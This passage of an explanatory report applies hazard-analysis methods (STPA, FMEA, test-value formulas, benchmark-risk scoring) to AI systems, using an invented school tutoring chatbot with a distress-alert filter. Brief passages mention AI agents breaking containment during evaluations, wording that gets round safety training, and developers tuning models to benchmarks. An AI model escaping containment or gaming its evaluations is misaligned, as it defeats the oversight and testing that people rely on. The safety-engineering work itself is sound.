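- a Canadian system that learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, with no human approving each dose
- text-to-image tools that artists use to make storyboards for videos

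For the storyboarding tools, the lead author interviewed eight people and ran a workshop for 15, with artists among them. The resulting list of losses includes creativity, diversity and accessibility, which an engineer alone might not have thought of. For the sepsis model, the lead author met the developer and a data scientist and worked mainly from a published paper. That list includes harm to the babies, wasted time, patients' privacy and the doctor's reputation, but has no separate entry for the parents. The interviews may not explain the difference between the lists, because medicine and art differ in many other ways, but parents would probably have asked for their own entry.

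Rismani and colleagues recommend drawing losses from published lists of AI harms, from regulations and from research with the people affected. The handbook tells analysts to begin by listing everyone with a stake in the system. Neither recommendation helps if analysts forget a group, and none of the later steps checks for missing groups.

### Step two: the control structure

Next, the analysts draw a *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls the system. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program. It sends commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback about the results. Controllers with more authority go higher up, so commands run down the page and feedback runs up. In practice, the commands shown may not be obeyed and the feedback may not arrive.

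The invented chatbot has five controllers.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (the tutoring company) | Sets the filter's sensitivity; decides what the memory keeps | Usage figures; complaints from schools |
| School | Opens the chatbot to a year group; sets the hours for alerts; assigns the counsellor's duties | The counsellor's report at the end of term |
| Counsellor | Meets a pupil; phones a parent; closes an alert | Alerts; what the pupil tells her |
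| Message filter | Alerts the counsellor | The latest message |
| Model | Replies to the pupil; brings up an earlier session | The pupil's messages; the stored history |

Some problems are already visible. The filter receives only the latest message, although the same product stores the history that would reveal a slow decline. Nobody tells the developer when the counsellor finds that an alert was false, so the developer could adjust the filter's sensitivity for years without knowing how often the filter is wrong.

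Missing feedback of this kind is common in software. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that developers usually design the command path with care and spend much less time, if any, on the feedback path. A typical diagram of a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes. In a diagram with only four, the analysts immediately noticed that one controller received too little information for the decisions it had to make.

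Different analysts will draw different diagrams. Some would object that an alert isn't a command, because the counsellor has authority over the case and the filter only informs her. Rismani and colleagues faced the same question with the sepsis model. If the hospital requires doctors to act on a warning, the model partly controls the doctors. Otherwise, the warning is feedback. The invented school requires its counsellor to respond to every alert, so the table lists an alert as a command. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing commands with feedback rarely affects the results much, since the last step covers missing and late feedback anyway.

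Leaving a controller out is more serious, because nobody will examine its commands. For example, the table omits parents, though they can take away the tablet or tell a child to stop using the chatbot. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts' values and assumptions affect the outcome. They also say that a diagram of commands and feedback describes shared decisions and social influence poorly. For instance, pupils might teach one another which words set off an alert, and the table has no natural place for that.

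### Step three: four questions about each command

The analysts now check each command for *unsafe control actions*, which are ways the command, or its absence, could lead to a hazard. They ask four questions. Could it be dangerous not to give the command? Could it be dangerous to give it? Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order? Could it stop too soon or go on too long?

Each answer has to include the circumstances that make the action unsafe. The handbook's main example is an automatic aircraft brake, which should come on after landing but would be dangerous during take-off. The analyst therefore has to add "during take-off" to "the brake comes on" for it to count as an unsafe control action.

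For the command "alert the counsellor", the analysts of the invented chatbot might write these answers:

- **Not given:** The filter sends no alert while a pupil's distress builds over several weeks.
- **Given when it causes harm:** The filter sends an alert whenever a pupil writes about a sad novel, so the counsellor stops reading alerts.
- **Given too late:** The school has set the system to hold alerts during holidays. A pupil asks for help on the first Saturday of half-term, and the counsellor gets the alert nine days later.
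- **Stopped too soon:** The system repeats an alert every hour until someone opens it. The counsellor opens one on her phone in a corridor, means to come back to it and forgets, and the reminders have stopped.

The question about stopping applies only to commands that last for some time, so it would not arise if the system sent a single email. A command can also last too long. If an alert stayed on a pupil's record for two years after the problem was over, teachers who saw it might treat her differently.

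Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. The action would therefore stay on the list even if somebody at the company objected that a teacher would notice a pupil in distress.

### Turning the answers into safety claims

Engineers invert each unsafe control action to get a rule for the controller. In the handbook, the brake must come on within "TBD seconds" (to be decided) of landing. STPA doesn't supply the number, so someone has to choose one before a test can show whether the system meets the rule. The numbers in this table are invented.

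| Problem | Safety claim | Suitable test | Would a test of single replies reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert while distress builds | When warning signs build up over four weeks, the counsellor gets an alert within a day of the last sign in at least 90 cases out of 100. | Four-week histories on accounts with full memories | No. Each message looks harmless alone. |
| Alerts about sad novels | In ordinary use by one year group, the counsellor gets no more than two false alerts a week. | A trial with a realistic amount of homework | Partly. It gives an error rate, but not the number of alerts in a week. |
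| Alerts sent days late | On any day of the year, an adult on duty gets the alert within five minutes. | Trial messages at night, at weekends and in holidays, with the school's own settings | No. The delay happens after the filter has flagged the message. |
| Reminders stop too soon | Reminders continue until the counsellor records that she has spoken to the pupil or handed over the case. | Trial alerts that staff open and then leave | No. The problem begins once someone opens the alert. |

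The claim about sad novels shows how a good test result can mislead. In the company's original test, the filter passed comfortably, sending six false alerts in 200 harmless conversations, or 3 per cent. Suppose a year group has 150 pupils who each have four conversations a week. At the same rate, their 600 conversations would produce 18 false alerts a week. If one pupil a fortnight discloses a real danger, the counsellor gets 36 false alerts for every true one. The test probably contained more tragedies than ordinary homework does, so the real rate may be lower, but even 1 per cent would mean six false alerts a week, three times the claim's limit.

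None of these tests needs a better language model or benchmark. Two of them need no data from teenagers' conversations except one message that reliably triggers the filter, and a staff member could run them in a week or two. The company hadn't run them because it thought of the alert as depending only on the filter's classification, which it had already tested.

### What "complete" covers

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete", because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. This shows only that the types are complete, not that the analysts have thought of every loss, controller, command or set of circumstances. In the first answer about alerts, for example, somebody had to think of "over several weeks", and a tired analyst might have written only "when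 a pupil is in danger".

The questions do make some omissions less likely, such as the shared tablet that the company had missed. One of the model's commands is to bring up an earlier session. If the analysts ask when that could be dangerous, they have to consider that the system treats whoever is using the account as its owner and gets no feedback that would correct this. They could then easily think of two sisters sharing a tablet, but they could still miss it. They might answer "when the earlier session was upsetting", which is also true, and go on to the next command.

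The case of the lonely pupils fits STPA less neatly, because each of the model's replies may be kind and sensible, with no single reply unsafe. The question about commands that go on too long at least leads analysts to ask how many hours of conversation are too many, but it gives them little reason to ask whether the pupil has anyone else to talk to.

The tables also leave a record. The invented chatbot has 11 commands and four questions for each, so the tables have 44 boxes. An outsider can see an empty box and ask why it's empty, which is much harder to do with a list from a brainstorming session.

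Filling in 44 boxes takes time, and many boxes will have more than one answer. A company can shorten the work by concentrating on one loss. It still needs the whole control structure, as Simon Mylius explains in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), but it then follows up only the unsafe control actions that could lead to that loss. The tutoring company might start with serious harm to a pupil and later consider pupils falling behind at school.

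### Step four: loss scenarios

Finally, the analysts write *loss scenarios*, short accounts of how each problem could arise and lead to a hazard. Some explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or fail to give a necessary one. The controller may have broken down, followed bad rules, received a bad instruction from another controller or acted on a wrong picture of the situation. Other scenarios explain why a correct command had no effect. In the invented trial, for example, the alerts sent on Friday evenings reached the counsellor's inbox, but nobody read them until Monday.

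Leveson and Thomas say that the most common mistake is to list single causes, such as "sensor failure", because the list hides how causes combine. A full scenario for the late alert might start with the counsellor complaining about constant alerts over *Romeo and Juliet*. The developer responds by offering schools a setting that holds alerts outside working hours, assuming that each hold will last one night. The school switches it on for the holidays too. On the first Saturday of half-term, a pupil writes that she can't go on. The filter flags the message within a second, but the setting holds the alert for nine days.

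Everyone in this scenario acted reasonably. The scenario also shows that the false alerts and the late alert are connected, though they looked like separate problems in the table. If the company had just made the filter more sensitive to catch more pupils in danger, the filter would have produced more false alerts and more schools would have switched on the setting.

Google had a real outage of a similar kind in 2021, which Falzone and Sloss of Google describe in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published by the computing association USENIX in December 2024. One of the company's programs monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses and reduces the allowance of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it calculated an allowance well below what the service needed. The system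 delayed the change for several weeks to give someone time to object, but it didn't notify anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

The program responded to the false figure as its designers intended, so a test of its calculations would have found nothing wrong. Google's engineers had put a lot of effort into those calculations and understood the incoming figures less well. They also had weeks to prevent the outage. A system can stay in a hazardous state for a long time before anyone is hurt, so looking for hazards instead of failures can give engineers time to prevent harm.

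Rismani and colleagues traced many of the hazards in the AI systems they studied to the organisations that build them. They drew three control structures for each of three systems and sorted the unsafe control actions into three groups. Some were malfunctions, such as an insulin pump releasing too little insulin. Others came from poor design or misuse. For instance, the team preparing data for the sepsis model might include measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, although the model is supposed to raise the alarm before doctors suspect it. The rest came from poor communication, such as when developers have no time to meet safety requirements before a launch or receive the wrong ones. The people who built a model often had no way to send feedback to those who had collected its data.

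A benchmark might detect the results of some of these problems but wouldn't identify their cause. Rismani and colleagues concluded that STPA's steps carry over to AI with a few adaptations, and they wrote a guide for people with no training in system safety. They checked their findings against earlier research and with experts in each subject. They didn't compare STPA with another method, so their study is evidence that people can use STPA on AI systems, but not that it helps them find more hazards.

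*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) can help with this last step. It connects each part of a control loop to features of AI that could make control fail, which gives analysts a list of possible causes to check. The paper uses the theory behind STPA, in which people have lost control whenever a system leaves the limits that keep it safe. This is broader than a powerful AI escaping from its makers, which is what people often mean by "loss of control". By the STPA definition, the counsellor's unread alerts are a small loss of control, even though each AI involved may be working exactly as its developers trained it to.

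This broad definition lets analysts use the same questions for a sudden escape and a slow decline in supervision, but it doesn't establish which is more likely or more serious. The prompts cover only a simple control loop in a system already in use. Barrett and colleagues have not yet fully dealt with groups of AI agents, systems that modify themselves, or controllers that combine people and AI. They also leave open whether the approach would work for AI much more capable than today's.

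### Whether analysts find more with STPA

Leveson and Thomas write that, in every comparison, analysts using STPA found all the causes that older techniques did and many more, in less time and at lower cost. But Leveson and Thomas developed and teach the method, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at STPA workshops for the details.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a more careful evaluation, described in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). Specialists from the FAA, NASA and three other aviation bodies learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems that had already been through the standard safety process. They then compared their findings with problems that had emerged in service, which neither they nor the original safety teams had known about during their analyses. The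 specialists had found real flaws that the original teams had missed.

Keeping the known problems secret was a good idea, because analysts who know how an accident happened can easily persuade themselves that their method would have predicted it. Most participants also believed that STPA would have caught the problems behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes more reliably than current methods, but this result deserves less weight because they already knew what those problems were.

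The evaluation also drew on only about 20 specialists, and its conclusions come largely from surveys of their opinions. None of them took an aircraft through a full certification with STPA. A second team will often find things the first missed, whatever method it uses, so some of the improvement may have come from simply repeating the analysis. The FAA reissued the report in May 2025 to add a missing code to the title page, so the later date doesn't indicate new evidence.

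*STPA at Google* (Falzone and Thomas, 2021) describes Google's use of STPA on systems made entirely of software, which resemble a chatbot more than an aircraft does. Mylius, who cites it, writes that pilot projects with STPA have brought tangible benefits while using modest resources. In 2024, Falzone and Sloss reported that an analysis took weeks of an engineer's time and that Google had found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. This is Google's own account, and nobody can say how many of those scenarios would have happened.

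John Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, the FAA evaluation and *STPA at Google*, so the three sources are less independent than they look. Some overlap is expected, because few people have the experience to run such projects. The evidence makes it likely that skilled analysts find real hazards with STPA that standard methods miss, but it doesn't show how many more they find in the same number of hours.

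STPA also takes considerable skill. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team needs an experienced facilitator, usually someone with years of practice on large projects. Holthaus reports that a two-day workshop at Google was too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure. Only about half of those who signed up for a later three-day workshop came, and most of those who did never tried STPA on their own systems. But Google is adapting the method to make it more practical, as its podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describes, and its engineers were still teaching it to outsiders in March 2026, at USENIX's *STPA for Software Workshop*.

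An AI company could get better evidence with fairly little effort. Mylius suggests that one or two people use STPA to analyse a single threat, compare the results with the hazards the company already knows about, and record how long it took. The company could improve on this by having a second team spend the same number of hours using the company's usual method, then checking both teams' lists against the following year's incidents.

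Companies may be reluctant to use STPA. The aviation specialists pointed out that a manufacturer has little reason to show regulators the new weaknesses it finds with a method that nobody requires. Coverage figures could make companies more reluctant, because each new hazard lowers a company's coverage until somebody writes a test for it. A company that searches thoroughly can then look worse than a competitor that never searched. A regulator who wants companies to search properly should ask to see the control structure and the tables as well as the percentage.

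## Ranking hazards with FMEA and deciding which get a test

STPA can identify several dozen ways the tutoring company's chatbot could do harm, but it doesn't rank them by importance, and the company can't test them all before term starts. Engineers have long handled this problem with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which is quick to learn but easy to misuse. A team scores each possible failure and works down from the highest score.

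### Scoring each failure

A *failure mode* is one way in which a part of a system, or a step in a process, can go wrong. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe the analysis in six steps:

1. List the parts and what each one has to do.
2. List the failure modes of each part. It may do nothing, do only some of its job, do too much, or do something nobody intended.
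3. Write down the effect of each failure and rate its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Write down the cause and rate how often the failure is likely to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. Write down the current checks and rate how hard it is to detect the failure with them, from 1 (easy) to 10 (nearly impossible).
6. Multiply the three ratings. The result is the *risk priority number*, which runs from 1 to 1,000.

Here are four rows of such an analysis for the invented chatbot, with illustrative scores.

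| Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Current check | Severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter sends no alert while distress builds for weeks | Adults find out too late | The filter sees only the latest message | Tests on new accounts with no history | 10 × 3 × 9 = 270 |
| The memory shows a private detail to another pupil | A secret gets out | Two pupils share a device | Complaints | 7 × 3 × 5 = 105 |
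| The model gets a sum wrong | A pupil loses marks | The model slips in long calculations | A set of sums with known answers | 3 × 8 × 3 = 72 |
| The model gives one harmful reply | A pupil follows dangerous advice | Odd wording gets round the safety training | Thousands of test prompts | 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 |

The slow build-up of distress ranks first among these failures, and a single harmful reply ranks last even though it is the easiest to test for. The company's original test could not detect the slow build-up.

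The low score for harmful replies depends on the company's existing test for them, which is the only reason the failure has a detection rating of 2. Without that test, the rating might be 9, and the score would rise to 9 × 2 × 9 = 162, the second highest in the table. A low score therefore means that the company can probably do without a further test, but not that it can drop the one it has.

The ratings also need written definitions, and definitions from other industries may not fit. Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* gives severity ratings of 7 and 8 to failures that greatly annoy customers, such as a product that doesn't work. By that definition, a day when the chatbot is offline would rate as severely as a leaked secret. The tutoring company should write its own definitions with the school counsellor before anyone starts scoring.

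### What the multiplication hides

Suppose one failure could kill a pupil but hardly ever happens, and current checks would often miss it. Multiplying its ratings for severity, occurrence and detection gives 10 × 1 × 6 = 60. Another failure, in which the chatbot misspells pupils' names in nearly every session, scores 3 × 10 × 2 = 60. Few parents would accept that the two failures deserve equal attention.

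The ratings are *ordinal*, which means they rank failures but do not measure the distance between them. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* gives the example of a doctor who rates recovery from 1 to 5. A patient rated 4 has done better than one rated 2, but not necessarily twice as well, so multiplying such ratings has no clear meaning.

FMEA ratings can be far out of proportion to the quantities they represent. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) studied a car's automatic braking system and rated everything from 1 to 5. An occurrence rating of 1 stood for a probability of 0.01 per cent and a rating of 5 for 50 per cent. A failure rated 5 is therefore 5,000 times as likely as one rated 1, but its occurrence rating makes the score only five times as large.

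In the same study, the analyst gave the top severity rating to an attack in which someone impersonates one of the car's measuring devices, because it could make the whole system unsafe. This failure still got the lowest score of all 21, 15 out of a possible 125, because the analyst considered an attack very unlikely. A warning that fails to appear on the dashboard scored 18. Sulaman and colleagues call the score misleading in such cases.

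The detection rating causes extra confusion because a high number means poor detection. Sulaman and colleagues define a rating of 5 as a very high chance of catching the fault, which is backwards, although they score their main example correctly. A team that followed the written definition would give its hardest-to-detect failures too low a priority.

Small differences between scores also mean little. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different scores. If a second analyst at the tutoring company scored the slow build-up of distress 10 × 2 × 7 = 140 and the leaked secret 7 × 4 × 6 = 168, the top two failures would swap places, even though no rating differed from the first analyst's by more than two points.

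### Ranking without the product

The simplest alternative is to sort by severity and use the other ratings only to break ties, which moves a single harmful reply from last place to second. A milder version keeps the product but adds an override for severe failures. Quality Digest (2020) compares two failures that both score 240. One could kill a customer, but the factory's checks usually catch it (10 × 8 × 3), while the other is a minor annoyance that the checks nearly always miss (3 × 8 × 10). Under the car industry's older rules, any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention whatever its score. Hospitals use similar overrides. In *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*, a team that handles drugs for clinical trials selected every failure with the top severity rating, as well as those with the highest overall scores.

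The American and German car industry bodies have since replaced the risk priority number with an *action priority* in their joint handbook, as VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) explains. The engineering society SAE International also added the method to its own standard, *J1739* (2021). To find the priority, the team looks up its three ratings in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*, the team must act on a high priority, by making the failure less likely or improving the controls, and should act on a medium one.

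The tutoring company could write a cruder table of its own:

- **High:** severity is 9 or 10, unless the failure is both rare (occurrence 1 or 2) and easy to detect (1 to 3).
- **Medium:** any other failure with a severity of 7 or more.
- **Low:** everything else.

Under these rules, the slow build-up of distress rates high, the harmful reply and the leaked secret rate medium, and wrong sums rate low. The two failures that scored 60 also get different ratings, high for the deadly one and low for the misspelt names. Anyone can read the rules and object to them, whereas multiplying the scores hides the same value judgements.

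Rules like these have a weakness when people apply them to AI, because a language model can output almost anything and a determined analyst can imagine nearly any failure leading to a death. If 30 of the company's 40 failures get a severity of 10, sorting by severity does little to help the company choose which to test. The team should rate the worst effect it can support with a plausible chain of events, and write the chain down.

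### FMEA and STPA on the same system

The first row of the chatbot's table came from the earlier STPA, and an engineer who looked only for faults in the filter might have missed it. The ranking is only as good as the list of failures, so it matters which method produces the better list.

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on the braking system. One author had already analysed it with STPA. Another, who had not seen those results, applied FMEA to the same documents and spent roughly the same time. They found 22 hazards with STPA and 21 with FMEA, for a total of 30 different hazards.

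Eleven STPA hazards correspond to 13 FMEA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each. STPA found another 11 hazards alone, and FMEA found another eight. Because of the double matches, the study's diagram shows 13 shared hazards and nine that only STPA found, while its detailed table lists 11 that only STPA found.

Three of the hazards that only STPA found involve the car braking unnecessarily. STPA asks when a command could be dangerous, which leads directly to such hazards, while an analyst who asks how the brakes could fail tends to think of brakes that don't work. The hazards that only FMEA found include the attacker and a computer that runs too slowly. This contradicts Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything the older techniques find, at least for this car. STPA did give more detailed causes, especially for late or missing signals.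 *A system safety approach* (2019), a comparison on a radiotherapy machine, also found that STPA identified more causal scenarios.

Counts like these depend on who decides whether two hazards are the same. Sulaman and colleagues matched FMEA's "display of warning fails" with a warning that stops too soon, and counted STPA's missing warning signal as a separate hazard. Another reader could easily have paired them differently. Different analysts also applied the two methods, which may explain some of the difference in results.

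Rismani and colleagues used both methods on image-generating AI, with the artists' storyboarding tool as their case. They looked at three stages.

| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the tool | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence, because the researchers did not try to list everything and did not follow up every command. The contents of the lists are more informative. Both methods showed that a filter for non-English text might also delete new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA showed that the ethics team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. FMEA missed this because it followed the steps of data preparation, and a late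 message between teams is not one of them.

The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis at each stage. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could have carried over to the other.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) found that participants using STPA scored 12 per cent higher on effectiveness than those using FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer on average. Leveson and Thomas had said that STPA takes less time. For the tutoring company, it makes sense to use both. Rismani and colleagues suggest starting with STPA, because changing how a system's parts interact is often harder than changing one part. The company can then use FMEA to score what it finds, and let the engineers who know each part add the failures that STPA missed.

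### Versions for machine learning, agents and benchmarks

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, say that teams building products with machine learning rarely adopt FMEA or STPA because these methods take time and require experienced specialists. They propose having language models do part of a modified STPA while people oversee the critical steps. Other researchers have tried to save effort by supplying lists of failures in advance.

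In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) apply FMEA to the process that produces a model. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles. They divide development into 11 steps, from requesting data to studying feedback after release, and provide a template of typical failures and remedies for each. For example, slow data collection can leave a car's model with pictures from the wrong season, and the remedy is to specify the season in the request. The invented chatbot's filter could have a similar fault if the company trained it on teenagers' messages from five years ago, since slang changes. Machine-learning engineers already know most of these remedies but, according to Schmitt and colleagues, tend to apply them only after performance drops.

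*The ML FMEA in Action*, a follow-up by Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, matches the template to five safety standards and guidelines, including two for automated driving. This makes the analysis easier to audit but doesn't show that it catches more failures.

A template for the development process reveals little about what an AI agent does once it can use tools. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, published in September, propose an "AI-FMEA" that covers this. They sort failures into four levels: a single component, the loop in which an agent acts and checks the result, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. Their summary table lists 12 failure modes with causes, warning signs and controls. One is "zombie memory", in which an agent keeps reusing stale information. Another is a failure to contain a system during an evaluation,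 which would have seemed far-fetched before the summer's break-ins.

The table is useful as a set of prompts, but it has no ratings for severity, occurrence or detection, so a team can't use it to rank hazards without adding its own. Its 12 entries also leave out failures specific to a particular product, such as a pupil relying on a chatbot in place of friends.

Tests can fail too. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studied 26 benchmarks and compiled 57 ways a benchmark can mislead someone who relies on it, along with 196 remedies. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, gives each failure a severity between 0 and 1 and initially assumes that the failure is certain to happen. A benchmark earns points for remedies that reduce the severity or the likelihood.

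Developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune a model to it. McGregor and colleagues give this failure a severity of 0.8. They estimate that restricting access to AILuminate, a safety benchmark, cuts the likelihood by 70 per cent. The remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a reasoning benchmark that anyone can download, gets none. All 26 benchmarks assessed had a significant weakness in at least one of five areas, which include correctness, coverage and how long the benchmark stays useful.

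The decimals look more precise than they are, because the severities and reductions come from the researchers' judgement. When five of them separately scored BBQ, the social-bias benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 remedies. Their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All five had helped build BenchRisk, so outsiders would probably agree less. BenchRisk is still a good checklist for a company about to rely on a benchmark, and it suggests why a test with an excellent reputation may have only a modest chance of revealing the hazard.

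### Choosing tests under a budget

Ranking hazards doesn't settle which tests to run, because a serious hazard may have no good test and a minor one may have a cheap and accurate test. A rough formula puts these considerations together:

Value of a test = chance that the hazard is present × chance that the test detects it × chance that someone acts on the finding × loss avoided − cost

Suppose two hazards would each cause a loss of 100 units, their tests cost the same, and the company is certain to act on what it finds. The first test detects its hazard 90 per cent of the time when it is present, but there is only a 2 per cent chance that it is. Before costs, the test is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × 100 = 1.8. The second test detects its hazard only 30 per cent of the time when it is present, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it is. This test is worth 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9, five times as much.

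Testers are often uneasy about running a weak test, and rightly so, because a pass is little evidence that the hazard is absent. If the second system passes, the chance that the hazard is present falls only from 30 to 23 per cent, even if the test never raises a false alarm. A weak test is still worth running because it might find the hazard, but the company shouldn't advertise a pass.

Repeating a weak test helps only if its misses are due to chance. If they are, a second run would add 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 100 = 6.3 to the test's value. But a second run of the invented company's first test would add nothing for finding slow distress, because it would again use new accounts.

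The value of a test depends partly on the chance that someone will act on the finding, which is easy to forget. When nobody was responsible for the unread weekend alerts, looking for them had no benefit to justify the effort. Sorting findings by severity can help. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapted FMEA to the warnings from an early-stage AI agent that did auditing work. In 220 runs on artificial documents, fixed rules sent 243 findings to people, few enough for a person to read, and left 10,210 to automatic tracking. But faults in how the system's parts fitted together masked the errors that the researchers had planted in the documents, so better sorting could not have brought those errors to anyone's attention.

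Suppose the tutoring company has eight weeks of testers' time and considers five tests. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | Hazard present | Test detects it | Company acts | Loss avoided | Value before cost | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial alerts at weekends and in holidays | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 100 | 27.0 | 1 |
| Two pupils on one device | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 50 | 10.8 | 2 |
| Four-week histories of growing distress | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 100 | 13.5 | 5 |
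| More prompts for harmful replies | 0.02 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 90 | 1.6 | 1 |
| More sums | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The first three tests take all eight weeks and have a total value of 51.3. A team that starts with all the short tests gets a value of 40.9 from five weeks' work. It then has three weeks left, which is too little time for the four-week histories.

FMEA ranks a failure higher when the company's existing checks are likely to miss it, while the formula in the table gives a proposed test less value when that test is likely to miss its hazard. The best candidates for a new test are therefore hazards that existing checks nearly always miss and the new test would often catch. Slow distress is one, with a detection rating of 9 today and a proposed test that would catch it half the time.

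The formula would always reject a hazard that nobody has a test for, since the chance of detecting it is zero. The hazard to lonely pupils would therefore go untested every year. The company should treat inventing a test as a separate investment and spread its cost over all the later versions of the chatbot that the test will be used on.

### The pull of what is easy to measure

The test of sums has an 81 per cent chance of finding a fault, compared with 15 per cent for the four-week histories, so a manager who counts the faults testers find will get many tests of sums. The developers whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed described a similar pull towards harms that are easy to define. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pull in research on severe risks. According to the paper, published attempts to quantify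 those risks mostly measure what a model can do, and researchers choose what to quantify based more on what they can already measure than on which risks matter most.

Writing out the formula makes this bias visible, because someone has to enter a small loss next to the easy test, but people can still choose convenient numbers. In the example with two hazards, the sharp test becomes the better choice if the chance of its hazard exceeds 10 per cent, and the first estimate was 2 per cent. If nobody at the company can rule out a chance that high, the calculation doesn't settle which test to run, and the company should report the break-even figure next to its choice.

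Estimates are especially unreliable when they multiply many uncertain numbers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates what a medium-sized chatbot service might pay each year for copyright violations. It multiplies five numbers: how often the model fails, how common the relevant requests are, how often a violation leads to legal action, how many requests the service gets, and the average damages. The result, given as an order of magnitude, is about 10,000 dollars. If each number were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 243. The estimate also counts only what the company would pay. A similar calculation for the tutoring chatbot would leave out any harm to a pupil whose family never sued.

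Teams can replace some guesses with records. In one published example from radiotherapy, where FMEA is common, nine people each guessed the ratings and then pooled them. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* instead estimates occurrence and detection from a clinic's own quality checks. The invented school could do something similar by listing last year's pupils who turned out to be in danger and counting how many had set off an alert. The count would miss any pupil whose trouble never came to light, but it would still be better than pooled guesses.

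Borrowing another organisation's scores is a bad shortcut. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* gathered 475 high-risk failures with risk priority numbers and warned readers not to analyse the scores, partly because clinics had used different scales. When a number has to remain a guess, Touzet and colleagues recommend asking experts in a structured way, checking how accurate those experts tend to be, and stating the uncertainty.

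### Weighting failures by how often people ask

One input that companies often can measure is how frequently users make a certain kind of request. Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, point out that a refusal rate treats all harmful requests as equally common. They suggest a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, so the figures are no guide to current models. The refusal rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The table converts the original figures to requests per million and adds a recalculation.

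| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Harmful answers per million, as printed | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 500 | 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 1,400 | 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 7,900 | 11,500 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 59,300 | 1,200 | 9,014 |

Two of the printed results don't follow from the formula. For violence, the formula gives 0.194 × 7,900 = 1,533, not 11,500, which would be more harmful answers than there were requests. Swapping the violence and sexual content request figures reproduces both printed results, so somebody probably mixed up the two rows. The table doesn't show whether the mistake is in the request figures or the results. This matters for choosing a test because violence ranks first in the printed results, but sexual content ranks first in the recalculated ones.

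The method is sound enough to use despite the slip. The four refusal rates all lie between 0.8 and 1, but the number of harmful answers people would receive differs several hundredfold between categories. The correction accounts only for frequency, not severity. On the recalculated figures, the model would give about 820 harmful answers on sexual content for each one on self-harm. A team that ranked its tests by these figures would put self-harm last unless it also judged a harmful answer on self-harm to be hundreds of times worse.

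Yu and colleagues include severity in a newer example about American teenagers who ask chatbots for help with their mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5 per cent of the time. The estimated burden of harm was still about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59 per cent and Claude's at 3 per cent. (The figures for a third model, from Google, are inconsistent, because its number of conversations is roughly double what its stated share implies.) The weighted figure would help a public health agency decide where to look first, but not a school choosing between the two models, because its pupils will use whichever one the school picks.

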